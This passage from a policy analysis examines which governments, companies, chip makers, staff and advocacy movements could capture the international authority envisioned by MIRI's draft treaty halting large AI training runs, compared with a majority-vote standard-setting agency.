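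The agencies have a legitimate reason to ask for military data centres to be exempt from inspection, because a foreign inspector could learn secrets unrelated to AI. But a government that wanted to hide a forbidden training run would probably put it there. The veto offers little protection, since American and Chinese agencies want the same exemption and neither government has much reason to deny it to the other. A challenge inspection wouldn't help either, because the host government could block it.

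Under Article X, the authority would also depend on these agencies' intelligence to find hidden chips.

In return, the agencies would receive a lot of information. The Technical Body must give the two powers everything it receives, unfiltered, and Article IX places American and Chinese auditors inside high-risk organizations. Inspectors may not carry data out of a training site, but the Technical Body can ask for copies of a model during training, and the draft is unclear about where those copies can go. Under Article XIII, countries get no access to models they didn't train unless the owner agrees, which seems to conflict with the duty to share everything. A French or Indian developer might reasonably worry that its work would end up with two foreign intelligence services.

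### AI developers and cloud firms

AI developers disagree about the general rules. The Brussels Times reported that executives linked to Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX have urged a slowdown, while the heads of Nvidia and Meta want to press ahead. Developers are therefore unlikely to campaign together for a higher cap. But a single developer can seek an exemption for itself without allies, and could keep the whole benefit.

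A leading American or Chinese AI company would have the best chance of capturing the authority through its own government, which would probably back it much as the Basel regulators backed their largest banks. A developer in another country would need the goodwill of both governments.

The Technical Body could favour a company less visibly through its list of approved techniques. Training runs above 10^22 operations may use only methods on this list. If the list included one company's method but not its rival's, the first company would gain an advantage that would not look like an exemption. It could argue, perhaps correctly, that the rival's method was untested.

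The authority could manage without any particular developer's products, but it would need people who understand them. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top companies employ about 5,000 technical researchers, and that only hundreds of people are critical to the most advanced work. Many of the experts judging a technique would have worked for a company that used it, or might hope to work for one.

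Cloud firms could benefit from the treaty without lobbying. Scher and colleagues expect many small owners to move their chips into larger data centres, where inspectors can monitor them, and to use them remotely. The firms that own those data centres could charge for the space, and might then ask for security standards that few competitors could meet. Inspectors might support the request because a few large sites are easier to watch than many small ones.

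### Chip-making firms and their home states

A handful of companies control the supply of AI chips. According to Scher and colleagues, Nvidia designs the vast majority of them, and TSMC in Taiwan makes about 90% of the most advanced processors. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest patterns on chips. Two or three companies, most of them South Korean, dominate the market for specialized memory, and Japanese firms supply important chemicals and equipment. Many of these companies are one another's customers, which should make it easier for them to lobby together.

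Chip firms might ask for limits on their own output. Article VI lets the Council cap annual chip production to prevent stockpiling. Suppose the industry sells 5 million chips a year at $30,000 each, and each costs $10,000 to make, for a profit of $100 billion. If a cap of 4 million raised the price to $40,000, the profit would rise to $120 billion. Article VIII also restricts research into better chips, which would protect the leading firms from inventive newcomers. But that restriction would also end the sale of upgrades, and a ban on large training runs might reduce demand so much that the industry lost money.

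The chip firms' most obvious threat, to stop supplying chips, would have little effect on an authority whose purpose is to limit computing. The draft already provides for halting production at factories that inspectors can't monitor. The authority would depend more on the firms' sales records and on their help in building monitoring devices into new chips.

Nvidia could work through the American government, but the other firms' home states start without a seat on the Council. The Netherlands, South Korea and Japan might cooperate in exchange for a seat. Short of a seat, they could also seek an invitation under Article III, which lets the Council invite selected countries to join its discussions and see sensitive information.

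Taiwan has the most important chip factories but would be in the weakest position, because China claims the island and would have a veto. Scher and colleagues suggest that Taiwan could declare itself bound by the treaty without signing it, as it does with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. But TSMC needs a steady supply of foreign chip-making equipment. The draft treaty requires the Council's consensus for sales of this equipment to members and presumes that sales to outsiders will be refused, so China could obstruct TSMC's purchases whether or not Taiwan counted as a member. The United States could do the same to Chinese chipmakers, so the two governments might bargain over both sets of purchases.

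### The authority's own staff

The staff would have excellent access and would be hard to replace quickly. Since their jobs would depend on the halt, they would probably seek longer restrictions and wider powers. The treaty has no end date, and Scher and colleagues leave the exact conditions for ending the halt open to debate. The Director-General can also create and disband technical divisions, and could use this power to get rid of a troublesome one.

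The staff would be in a weaker position because they couldn't legally hide information from Washington or Beijing, and either government could veto their decisions. They would have more freedom to act at the expense of other countries, which wouldn't automatically see the same data.

The greater danger may be that governments or companies use the authority's staff for their own ends. The UN Charter forbids UN officials to take instructions from governments, but the MIRI draft has no such rule for the authority's staff and doesn't restrict the jobs they can take after they leave. The draft strongly protects whistleblowers who report violations of the treaty or activities that seriously risk human extinction. An employee who revealed that a carve-out was a political favour might not qualify, because a carve-out that the Council allowed wouldn't violate the treaty.

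### Movements for and against AI development

People who want to stop superintelligence have built a broad coalition. Andrea Miotti, founder of the campaign group ControlAI, writes in the online magazine Persuasion that more than 150 British and Canadian lawmakers have warned of the danger and called for binding limits. He lists Susan Rice, a former US national security adviser, and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump, among supporters of a prohibition. Such a coalition can agree on a slogan more easily than on the details of a permit. Its members have little to gain personally, so Olson would predict that most would leave the work to others after the treaty passed.

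This movement's best opportunity would be in hiring, because the authority would need experts who took the danger seriously, and many of them would come from the movement. Through the Research Controls division, they could widen the definition of prohibited research under Article VIII. This would be capture only if they pursued their own cause against the treaty's purposes, for instance by blocking a medical system they knew was safe. Scher and colleagues themselves warn that "overzealous actors" could impose restrictions with little benefit.

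People who want faster AI development have richer allies than people who want it slowed. In a "bootleggers and Baptists" coalition, they could be the Baptists, citing medicine or economic growth to argue for exemptions that developers would profit from. Neither movement would have a vote, and the authority could operate without either, so both are poorly placed to capture it unless a government or company adopts their cause.

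### The ranking under two designs

The table ranks the candidates from 1 (best placed) to 6. The last column is for a different kind of authority, a standard-setting agency with many members, like the one leaders proposed in September 2026.

| Candidate | Likeliest favour under the MIRI draft | Clause | MIRI draft | Many-member agency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States and China | Paired exemptions for their own companies | Vetoes (III), carve-outs (IV) | 1 | 2 |
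| Military and intelligence services | Light checks on their data centres | Sensitive sites (VII) | 2 | 6 |
| AI developers and cloud firms | A carve-out, or a rule that rivals can't meet | Carve-outs and approved techniques (IV), chip sites (V) | 3 | 1 |
| Chip-making firms and their home states | Production limits and a say in equipment sales | Chip production (VI) | 4 | 4 |
| The authority's staff | Longer restrictions and wider powers | Director-General's powers (III) | 5 | 3 |
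| Movements for or against AI | A wider research ban, or more carve-outs | Research limits (VIII), carve-outs (IV) | 6 | 5 |

The leaders' appeal left most of the second design open. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) reports that the appeal was not binding and set no technical thresholds. Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, compared the proposed body to the International Atomic Energy Agency, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). The ranking assumes that each country has one vote, that a majority can adopt a standard, and that governments enforce it themselves.

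Under those rules, the United States and China would lose their vetoes and could be outvoted. The United States was outvoted in November 2026, when a UN committee approved a Russian-drafted resolution on AI governance by 79 votes to 57 over American and European objections, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026). China voted with the majority. It has also been recruiting partners, and *UN Pushes AI Governance as China Courts Developing Nations* (Mills, 2026) reports that 29 countries had signed up to a Chinese-led AI cooperation organization when it launched in July. China might therefore do better than the United States in an agency where every country had a vote.

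Losing a vote matters less to a country that can ignore the result. The American representative told the UN Security Council in September that the United States opposed global governance of AI, according to CNews' *Россия добилась принятия в ООН своей резолюции о развитии ИИ* (2026). Other members would want the United States to join and might offer it weaker standards in return.

The military services rank last because they would have little left to lobby for. The resolution passed in November excluded military uses of AI from the start, and a new agency might do the same.

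Developers move into first place if the authority is a standard-setting agency, because it would have to turn broad principles into technical requirements. Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?* describes an emerging system in which standards bodies do this work, while governments have yet to settle who has the power to enforce the results. A large company can send engineers to every meeting for years, as the makers of formula milk did at Codex. Fewer governments could check its arguments than at Codex, because most members would have no leading AI company.

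A standard would be worth more to these companies if countries refused to buy products that didn't meet it. PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026) reports that Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr want middle powers such as India, Japan and the EU countries to do this. French President Emmanuel Macron made a similar proposal for the principles of the Paris Call, dpa-AFX reported. Refusing to buy could force reluctant developers to accept safety tests, but it would also give the largest developers a reason to favour expensive ones. A test costing $50 million would be a minor expense for a company worth hundreds of billions, but could keep a start-up out of all those markets.

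The staff would have more freedom than under the MIRI draft, because with many governments involved, each would have less reason to watch them. Campaigners might gain a little too, if the agency admitted observers as Codex does. The chip-making states would each have a vote, except Taiwan, which isn't a UN member.

More groups could therefore influence the second authority, but each favour would usually be worth less, because a country that disliked a standard could refuse to adopt it, as China did with the Codex limits on ractopamine. Under the MIRI draft, by contrast, a developer without an exemption couldn't legally train a model above the cap in any member country.
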